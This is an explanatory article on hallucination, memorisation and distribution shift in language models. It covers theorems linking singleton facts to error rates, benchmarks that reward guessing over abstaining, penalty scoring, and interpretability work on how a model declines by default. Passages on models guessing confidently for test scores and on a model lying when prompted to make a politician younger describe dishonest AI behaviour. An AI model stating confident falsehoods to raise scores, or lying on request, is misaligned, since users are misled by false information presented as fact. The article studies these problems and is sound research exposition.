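# Hallucination, memorisation and distribution shift in generative AI models, and how the setting of use changes them

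## The three failures and the terms needed to discuss them

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text, images, speech or code after training on very large collections of existing material. The best known are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three kinds of failure recur across generative models. A model may state something false as though it were fact, which researchers call hallucination. It may reproduce passages of its training text through memorisation, meaning that training stored those passages in the model. It may also do worse under distribution shift, when people use it on material unlike its training data or the world has changed since training ended.

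A small example shows all three. Suppose a language model finished training while a certain woman was her country's head of government. Some time later a user puts three questions to it, with no web search available:

1. When was the head of government born? Thousands of documents in the training data give the date, and the model answers correctly.
2. When was a certain village schoolteacher born? The date appeared once, in a local newspaper's obituary. The model produces a date, and it is almost certainly wrong.
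3. Who is the head of government? The model names the same woman, as nearly every document in its training data did. She has since lost an election.

All three answers are written in the same fluent, assured style. Their difference in quality has to do with how a model produces text.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon". The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the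 tokens before it. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sequence has a probability of 0.36.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program runs through web pages, books and code, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to give that token a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 8.5 bits if it was 1 in 365. Nothing in the procedure marks a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model receives only examples of fluent language. The pretrained model continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question, as an exam paper would.

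Post-training turns this program into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, on judgements about which of two replies is better, or with rewards for results that a computer can check, such as code that runs. Most of a model's factual information comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly shapes how the model uses it, including whether it responds with an answer, a refusal or "I don't know".

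Once training ends, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. To produce an answer, the software picks one next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can pick the most probable token every time, in which case the same question should always yield the same answer. More commonly it uses sampling, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lemley and Cooper explain that answers therefore vary because of sampling, not because the model has changed.

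The model assigns nearly all the probability to one date for the head of government's birthday, and almost every draw gives the right answer. It spreads the probability over many dates for the schoolteacher's birthday, so someone who asks three times may get three different dates, each stated confidently in a complete sentence.

The spread of probabilities thus carries some information about how far to trust an answer, provided that the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gave each of 365 dates an equal chance of being the schoolteacher's birthday, it would be perfectly calibrated across many such people, but would be wrong 364 times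 out of 365 if it had to name a date. A token's probability also reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. If half the training documents use "14 March" and half use "March 14", the probability of the next token splits between the two wordings even though the day is not in doubt.

Abstention means declining to answer a question or saying that one does not know. A factual question therefore has three possible outcomes (right, wrong and no answer), and a model can make fewer errors by abstaining more often, without having learned any new facts. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but it would be useless. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

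### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the model's sources. The schoolteacher's birthday is a clear example. The words "presented as fact" exclude fiction a user asked for and tentative answers such as "perhaps in the spring".

Researchers also use other definitions of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as plausible falsehoods. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes content that contradicts itself or has no reliable basis. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness, which is one reason researchers dispute what their tests measure.

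*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Research on summaries then applied it to any statement that the original document did not support, even a true one. The paper gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is right about the world but wrong about the passage. So before we call an answer a hallucination, we have to decide what counts as the truth, what the model was given, and which source prevails when two conflict.

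A statement is grounded if it is supported by a source that the model was given, found or cited. A closed-book answer comes from the weights alone, as all three answers in the example do.

Hallucination is easily confused with lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual philosophical definition, in which a liar states what he believes to be false and intends the hearer to accept it. It defines a model's "belief" as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. A model that gives a different birthday for a schoolteacher at each attempt has no consistent answer to contradict, so it is not lying. By this definition, a model does lie if it gives a head of government's correct birthday when asked neutrally but a false one when told to write a press release that makes her younger. Better knowledge of birthdays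 would not prevent that lie. Whether it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models remains unsettled, so *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition of deception.

The boundary between hallucinations and reasoning errors is less clear. A model might have the correct dates for the head of government's birth and her first day in office, subtract one from the other incorrectly, and give her age as 52 when it was 51. The claim is false and stated confidently, like a hallucination, but the cause is an arithmetic error rather than a missing fact. The remedy therefore differs, since giving the model her biography would not fix the subtraction. Liu and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for cases in which the model's picture of the world is wrong. They exclude bad plans built on a correct picture, as well as confident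 answers that a model gives despite uncertainty because its training rewarded them. The last exclusion is hard to accept, because Kalai and colleagues regard this rewarded guessing as the reason hallucinations survive post-training, and a user who sees only the false sentence cannot tell whether it came from a guess or from a wrong picture of the world. The definition used here is based on the output, so it includes confident guesses.

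### Memorisation

Memorisation occurs when a model's weights store information about particular training examples, beyond the general patterns they share. When a model has memorised a passage, it assigns each successive token a far higher probability than any alternative. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a die weighted to land on three 95% of the time. The weights do not contain the passage as a file, and even the people who built the model usually cannot point to where it is stored.

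Researchers therefore look for memorisation from the outside, through extraction, which means getting the model to output specific training data word for word or nearly so. They often enter the opening of a passage and check whether the model produces the rest. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats a successful extraction as evidence of memorisation, which is a broader concept than extraction. A failed attempt proves much less, because another prompt might have worked. Models can also output training text when nobody is trying to obtain it, which the technical literature calls regurgitation.

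*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from knowledge. A model that can use the fact that Paris is France's capital in any context has knowledge, while one that holds the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised it. By that standard, the head of government's birthday is knowledge, because it appeared in the training data in many wordings and the model can state it in new ones. If the model reproduces a paragraph of her official biography exactly, it has memorised that paragraph.

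The distinction is less clear for rare facts. No general rule predicts a birthday, so a model that reliably gave the schoolteacher's would have to be storing information from that one obituary, even if it worded the answer differently. *FictionalQA* (2025) accordingly uses the term factual memorisation alongside verbatim memorisation, and observes that models very often learn facts without storing any document word for word. But a correct output is not always evidence of storage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen because it has learned to add.

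Memorisation also differs from overfitting. A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it predicts new ones worse. Usually, its error keeps falling on the training data while rising on unseen data. According to *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), overfitting is sufficient for memorisation but not necessary, although memorisation was long thought to be a by-product of overfitting. A model can memorise some training passages word for word while still getting better at predicting new text.

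Users sometimes want exact recall. A lawyer who asks for the wording of a statute needs that wording, not a fluent paraphrase. But recall does harm when the model reproduces a private person's address or a chapter of a copyrighted novel. Whether memorisation is a failure therefore depends on the use. Partial memorisation can be the worst case for the lawyer, because the model reproduces the opening of the section accurately and then invents the rest in the same legal style.

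### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in the inputs or in their correct answers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how inputs relate to answers. An image classifier that learned from photographs of dogs on grass may fail on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture is unfamiliar, but the correct label is still "dog". The question about the current head of government shows the other kind of change, because its wording is the same as in training but the correct answer is different. The causes listed in the paper include training samples that never represented the intended use and environments that change after training. For example, a model of electricity demand can fail because the climate and the energy supply have changed.

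The outdated name is an error even though the model recalled its training data correctly. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers that were once true from fabricated ones, and notes that models can give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. The name also meets the definition of a hallucination, because it is false and presented as fact. One answer can involve more than one of the three terms because "hallucination" describes an output, "memorisation" describes what the weights hold, and "distribution shift" describes how training relates to use. A news search would correct the name, but further training on the same old documents would only increase the model's confidence in it.

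Distribution shift differs from an attack in that nobody intends it. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural changes in the data from inputs that someone has deliberately manipulated. For speech models, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) separates accents, background noise and echo from recordings deliberately altered to change the model's behaviour. Both shift and attacks can give a model inputs unlike its training data. But an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail and then uses them, so a low error rate among ordinary users does not show that the model can withstand an attack.

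### Deployment context

The deployment context is the setting in which a model is used: who asks, what information the model is given, what it is allowed to do, who checks its output and how serious the consequences of errors are. The example of the schoolteacher's birthday shows how much each of these can matter.

The questions a model gets depend on who is using it. A quiz app gets questions about famous people, while a family-history service gets mostly questions about people who appear in the training data once or never, so the same model would be wrong far more often in the family-history service. Who is asking also affects whether an error is noticed, since the schoolteacher's daughter would spot a wrong date at once and a stranger would not.

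If the service supplies the obituary along with the question, the model can ground its answer in that text instead of relying on its weights. Products also include other software around the model, such as the output filters that Lemley and Cooper mention, which may keep a memorised passage from reaching users.

A user can ignore a wrong date in a chat window. An agent, a system in which the model operates other software, might enter that date in a pension record and send a letter based on it. A clerk would catch the mistake by comparing the record with a birth certificate, but would miss it if they only checked that the text read well. Some systems have no human review.

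The error loses a point in a quiz, but in the pension office it may deprive someone of months of payments. Declining to answer also has consequences, which are trivial in the quiz but may be serious for a person who needs a decision that day. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the problem, the application and the users. The level of confidence below which a model should decline to answer therefore varies too.

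The following sections explain how each failure arises, how often it occurs, and how a remedy for one can make another worse. They then show how the setting changes both the number of errors and the harm they do, so an error rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to another.

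## Why training produces confident false statements

A model asked for the birthday of a schoolteacher it has no information about will usually name a date rather than say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues trace this behaviour to both stages of training. They prove that a model fitted closely to its training text in pretraining will make some false statements, even if every sentence in the text is true. Post-training could remove those statements, but developers compare models mainly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's expected score. Their claim about post-training rests on a simple calculation and on a view of how laboratories work, which is harder to establish.

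### Writing statements and judging them

The proof links writing statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging is binary classification, which means sorting items into two classes, here valid and invalid. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model that judges validity badly must also write invalid statements. The known causes of misclassification, which statisticians have studied for decades, are therefore also causes of hallucination.

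The analysis covers all plausible statements, leaving out gibberish. These are divided into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| statements respectively. The training text contains only valid statements. In the judging test, half the items come from the training text, where common statements appear more often than rare ones. The other half are errors picked at random with equal probability.

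A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test items on which this rule gives the wrong verdict. The theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training text that the rule accepts and the share of the model's output that it accepts.

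Suppose the training text should mention 1,000 people equally often, each with one true birthday. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. Suppose also that the model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It mentions the other 200 people as often as it should, but spreads their probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each statement about them therefore has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold, so the rule rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Doubling it gives 20%, and subtracting |V|/|E| lowers that by about 0.3 points. δ is zero because the accepted statements make up 80% of both the text and the output. By the theorem, the model must be wrong at least 19.7% of the time.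 Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements are about the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, and on average only 1 in 365 of those gives the right date.

The general proof treats the two possible mistakes in judging separately. A false statement that the rule accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging.

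If the rule rejects true statements, the argument uses δ. Suppose the rejected statements make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. When δ is small, about 20% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be false. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

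The bound applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, because the proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on any particular neural network design.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and the pretraining objective favours a small δ. Suppose the accepted statements make up 80% of the training text but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Raising the probability of all of them by the same small factor, and shrinking everything else to keep the total at one, would lower the prediction penalty on 80% of the text and raise it on the other 20%, so the average penalty would fall. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the average penalty initially changes at a rate of exactly δ under this adjustment. While δ is above zero, an adjustment of this kind can therefore lower the average penalty, and training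 to minimise that penalty should find it, provided the model is flexible enough to make roughly that adjustment.

A model can have a small δ, or be well calibrated, without knowing much. For example, a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero. But δ differs slightly from calibration, because it compares the model's output with the training text at a single threshold.

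The direct evidence that pretrained models are calibrated comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. OpenAI found in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer options closely matched the share of correct answers after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning (post-training with rewards). Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint the result as consistent with their theory, but note that calibration over four answer options differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

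### Facts that appear only once

The theorem does not specify which statements a model will judge badly. Kalai and Vempala distinguish facts that follow from rules from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 follows from a rule that a model can learn from other examples. No such rule determines what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, so no amount of other text would help a model tell the true statement that she had a tuna sandwich from a false one.

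For arbitrary facts, we can calculate how often the judging rule fails. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing the model learned can depend on it, so we can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the rule accepts 30% of the dates for that person. It then has a 70% chance of rejecting the true date and a 30% chance of accepting a randomly chosen false one. These average to 50%, as they would for any other share of accepted dates. The rule's failure rate across all questions is therefore roughly half the share that concern people the model has never read about. Doubling it, as the theorem requires, gives an error rate roughly equal to that share.

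Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a training set, but singletons, the facts that appear in it only once, give an estimate. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, of which 200 concern people mentioned only once. If we remove one mention at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere in the other 999 is exactly 20%. A new mention from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new mentions should concern people who are not in the collection.

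Singletons are therefore used to estimate how much is missing from the training data. A model could memorise every singleton and still meet the theorem's bound exactly, so the theorem does not imply that models get singletons wrong. Real models often fail to retain a date that appeared only once in training, such as the one in the schoolteacher's obituary, and these failures add to the errors the theorem predicts.

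Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this result, in which they called singletons "monofacts". Their setting had no questions and no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both. In their version each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, and the training text pairs the question either with that answer or with "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

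error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. The logarithmic term allows for the chance that the training set is an unrepresentative sample.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full formula gives a lower minimum. With 364 wrong dates per person, its second term subtracts about half a percentage point, and its third term depends heavily on the amount of data.

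| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With unlimited data, the minimum would be 19.5%, so "at least 20%" is that limit rounded up. The 20% figure is still a good estimate of an ideal memoriser's error rate. The same theorem describes a method with a δ of zero that stores every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

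### How well the assumptions fit

The result assumes error-free training data. Real training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, which a model can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the result implies.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that there is only one way to write each fact. They expect more errors where there are several, but do not prove this. The assumption matters because a model that is calibrated over words may not be calibrated over facts. They give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These older models are naturally calibrated word by word, but they write mostly gibberish. Testing the theory on a modern model would mean grouping all the ways of stating each fact, which is much harder than reading off token probabilities.

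The most restrictive requirement is that facts have no pattern, meaning that every answer on the list must be equally likely to be right. Birthdays come close to meeting it, but a surname or native language narrows down a person's likely birthplace, so a model can do better than chance on the birthplaces of people it has never read about. The singleton rate then overstates the minimum error rate. The list must also be long. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes the term 2/|E| equal to 2 and leaves no bound. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem that removes the option to abstain.

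Kalai and Vempala allow some departure from pure chance, as long as no unseen statement is too much more likely than average to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper that adds its own lower bounds, points out that one form of Kalai and Vempala's 2023 result gives no meaningful bound once the training collection is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Removing that limit requires a further assumption about the unseen statements' probabilities.

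Finally, the theorem assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as the questions in training. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be higher when it doesn't hold. Higher error rates are likely for the family-history service in the earlier example, but the error rate on the quiz app's questions could be well below the singleton rate.

Language models became notorious for inventing books and articles, but these hallucinations have little to do with singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's website, in a CV and in several indexes. A database built from the same training text would make fewer of these errors. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references is not statistically necessary, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since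 a model's weights also have to store many other kinds of information.

Classifiers also fail when they cannot represent the distinction they need, and the general theorem covers that case. A trigram model that has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" uses only the last two words, "out of", so it makes the same prediction as it would if the sentence began with "He". It must therefore be wrong about "her mind" or "his mind" at least half the time. Letter counting is a modern example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes such a word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. More spelling data might not have helped V3, but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

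### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

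The direction agrees with the theory, but the slope is only half what the slogan about 20% suggests. On that line, a singleton rate of 20% goes with a hallucination rate of about 10%. The results do not contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons. But in these results the singleton rate alone predicts the error rate poorly. The exact relationship varied so much between kinds of model and data that Miao and Kearns drew only qualitative conclusions.

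They then trained four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations where fewer facts were singletons. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each during the last third of training. This cut hallucinations in the smallest T5 model by about 40% but increased them in the GPT-2 models. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced hallucinations in the GPT-2 models, but only by 8–10%. The GPT-2 result is more relevant because today's chatbots mostly share that family's basic design.

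The reduction may also matter less to users than it seems. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote without being asked a question. They believe that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so it states uncertain ones less often. But a user who asks about a particular obscure person chooses the subject for the model. On direct questions, the treated T5 model's accuracy stayed roughly the same, while ordinary training slowly kept improving it.

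The experiment used small models that learned invented facts in a late stage of training, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is in a commercial system. It was also not fully independent of the theory, because the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers.

### Why a model can avoid hallucinating

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the idea that hallucination is unavoidable, although the title of the 2023 paper suggests it. The bound applies to calibrated models, so a model that no longer matches its training text can fall outside it. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial example of a system that never hallucinates, which answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

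In the world of 1,000 people, suppose the model says "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have guessed a birthday for one of the 200 unknown people. The rule then accepts everything the model outputs, namely the 800 true birthdays and "I don't know", which is now very common. But the accepted statements make up only 80% of the training text, where people state birthdays and hardly ever say that they don't know them. The gap, δ, is now 20%, which cancels the bound. The model is therefore miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, even though none of its answers are false.

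Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough. A model that matches the text learns to say the phrase as often as the writers did, even though its gaps in knowledge differ from theirs. The fix has to come after pretraining and depend on what the particular model has learned. The next section discusses whether a model carries usable signs of its own uncertainty. A model that abstains also gives a narrower range of answers, and other theorists have studied this trade-off between validity and breadth.

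Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. Their example of a database with a calculator shows that a system free of hallucinations can exist. But such a system is far less useful than a chatbot, and the example does not show how low the error rate of a broadly useful assistant could go.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

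Assistants still guess after post-training. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none responded with "I don't know" or a request for context. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), Horokh and Rizzo's notes of a lecture by Kalai, records another attempt by a Claude model, "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

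A proposed explanation for confident false statements is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average. Since c is always above zero, abstaining is never the best choice. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guessed at random would earn about three points and make about 997 false statements, but it would rank above an otherwise identical model that abstained.

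Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on only 2.6%. It scored higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to its abstentions.

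To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models) from four prominent leaderboards.

| How the benchmark awards points | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Match with a reference answer, or correct option | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
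| Automatic check of the result | IFEval (following instructions), SWE-bench (repairing software) | None |
| Rating out of ten by a language model | WildBench (real user requests) | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help solve the user's problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. The ten benchmarks were chosen for their prominence and are not a representative sample of all tests, but the argument concerns prominent tests, because developers advertise those scores. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but this does not measure hallucination. A model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

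Dedicated hallucination tests already exist, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that more of them would help. They compare the problem with a chatbot that begins too many replies with "Certainly". One extra test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers a model's score on nearly all the main benchmarks, so a single hallucination test would have to offset all of them. Web search reduces the number of questions a model cannot answer, but when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than abstaining. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

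The calculation proves that these tests reward guessing, but not that assistants guess because of the tests. That would require evidence that developers choose models and training methods by these scores, which Kalai and colleagues assert but do not measure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on accuracy, so the incentive to score well evidently does not always decide which models developers release.

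### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L, which is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above t can therefore set L to t/(1 − t).

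A target of 50% thus requires a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, as in the *Nature* version. The first version of the paper mistakenly gives 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence. A target of zero has no penalty, so the test becomes an ordinary right-or-wrong exam.

Exams have long used such penalties, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer suggestion is to state the penalty in each question of the main benchmarks. Developers could dispute whether an unstated penalty was fair, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every penalty level by answering more freely when the penalty is lower. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check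 it from the answers alone, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would favour a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. They applied the method to four leading models on SimpleQA. The table gives average points per question.

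| Model | No penalty, single answer | No penalty, with comparison | Stated penalty of 1, single answer | Stated penalty of 1, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The comparison method lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy but raises every score when the penalty is applied. This holds even if the model isn't told about the penalty. With an unannounced penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty also helped without the method, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

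Announcing the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment also did not include training a model on the new scores to see whether it hallucinated less, which is the step that matters most to the proposal.

Adoption has been limited. In the published paper, Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic as their example of a laboratory that penalises errors. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This corresponds to a confidence target of 50% for every question, and Kalai and colleagues suggest adding the rule to the prompts. OpenAI's December 2025 guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a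 wrong one, but give no numerical values. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues repeat the survey of ten benchmarks with the same result, and name no major leaderboard that has changed its rules.

Researchers have also worked on rewarding abstention or truthfulness during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats the decision to answer as something a model can learn, and builds on earlier work including TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method for truthfulness. Such training can change a model without any change to leaderboards, but a model that abstains more will still lose points on them.

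Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, which is a practical objection to stated penalties. A model could learn to obey a penalty printed in a test question and still guess when a user asks for a birthday without mentioning one. Tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but their designers must decide how heavily to penalise each error. Sorting replies into right, wrong and no answer also leaves out useful ones in between, such as "probably in the autumn, but I'm not sure of the date".

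## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if something in the model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Without such a signal, a model that abstained on a third of its questions would lose the same proportion of its right answers as of its wrong ones. Researchers have found the signal both in the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and in how much its answers vary when someone asks the same question several times. But it is weaker than some of the headline results suggest, and it often reflects whether a subject is familiar rather than whether the model has the particular fact.

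### Declining by default

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, so researchers train a second network to re-express the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match something recognisable, such as Texas or the names of sports.

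In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For each prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the next token. They then raised or lowered those features in the real model to test whether its output changed as the trace predicted.

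When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. When given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, without the chat formatting, it wrote "Pickleball". The tendency to guess had therefore survived post-training, and something in the chat setting was suppressing it.

The trace suggested that a group of "can't answer" features pushes the reply towards an apology. Features active on almost any chat prompt switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the group's activation. The name Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known answer" features. These suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, so the model answers "Basketball" instead of apologising.

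| Question | Change made inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Raise "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline, which the researchers had not expected |
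| A paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" features | Hallucinates instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Lower "known answer" features a lot | Eventually declines instead of hallucinating |

The model hallucinated on the Karpathy question without any interference. It credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. On the Karpathy prompt, the "known answer" features were only weakly active, but they still inhibited the default refusal. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a misfire in which the familiar name switches off the refusal and the model then has to produce something plausible.

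If this account is right, the village schoolteacher is a fairly safe subject for such a model, because her name would not switch off the default. A regional politician with a few dozen press mentions would be riskier.

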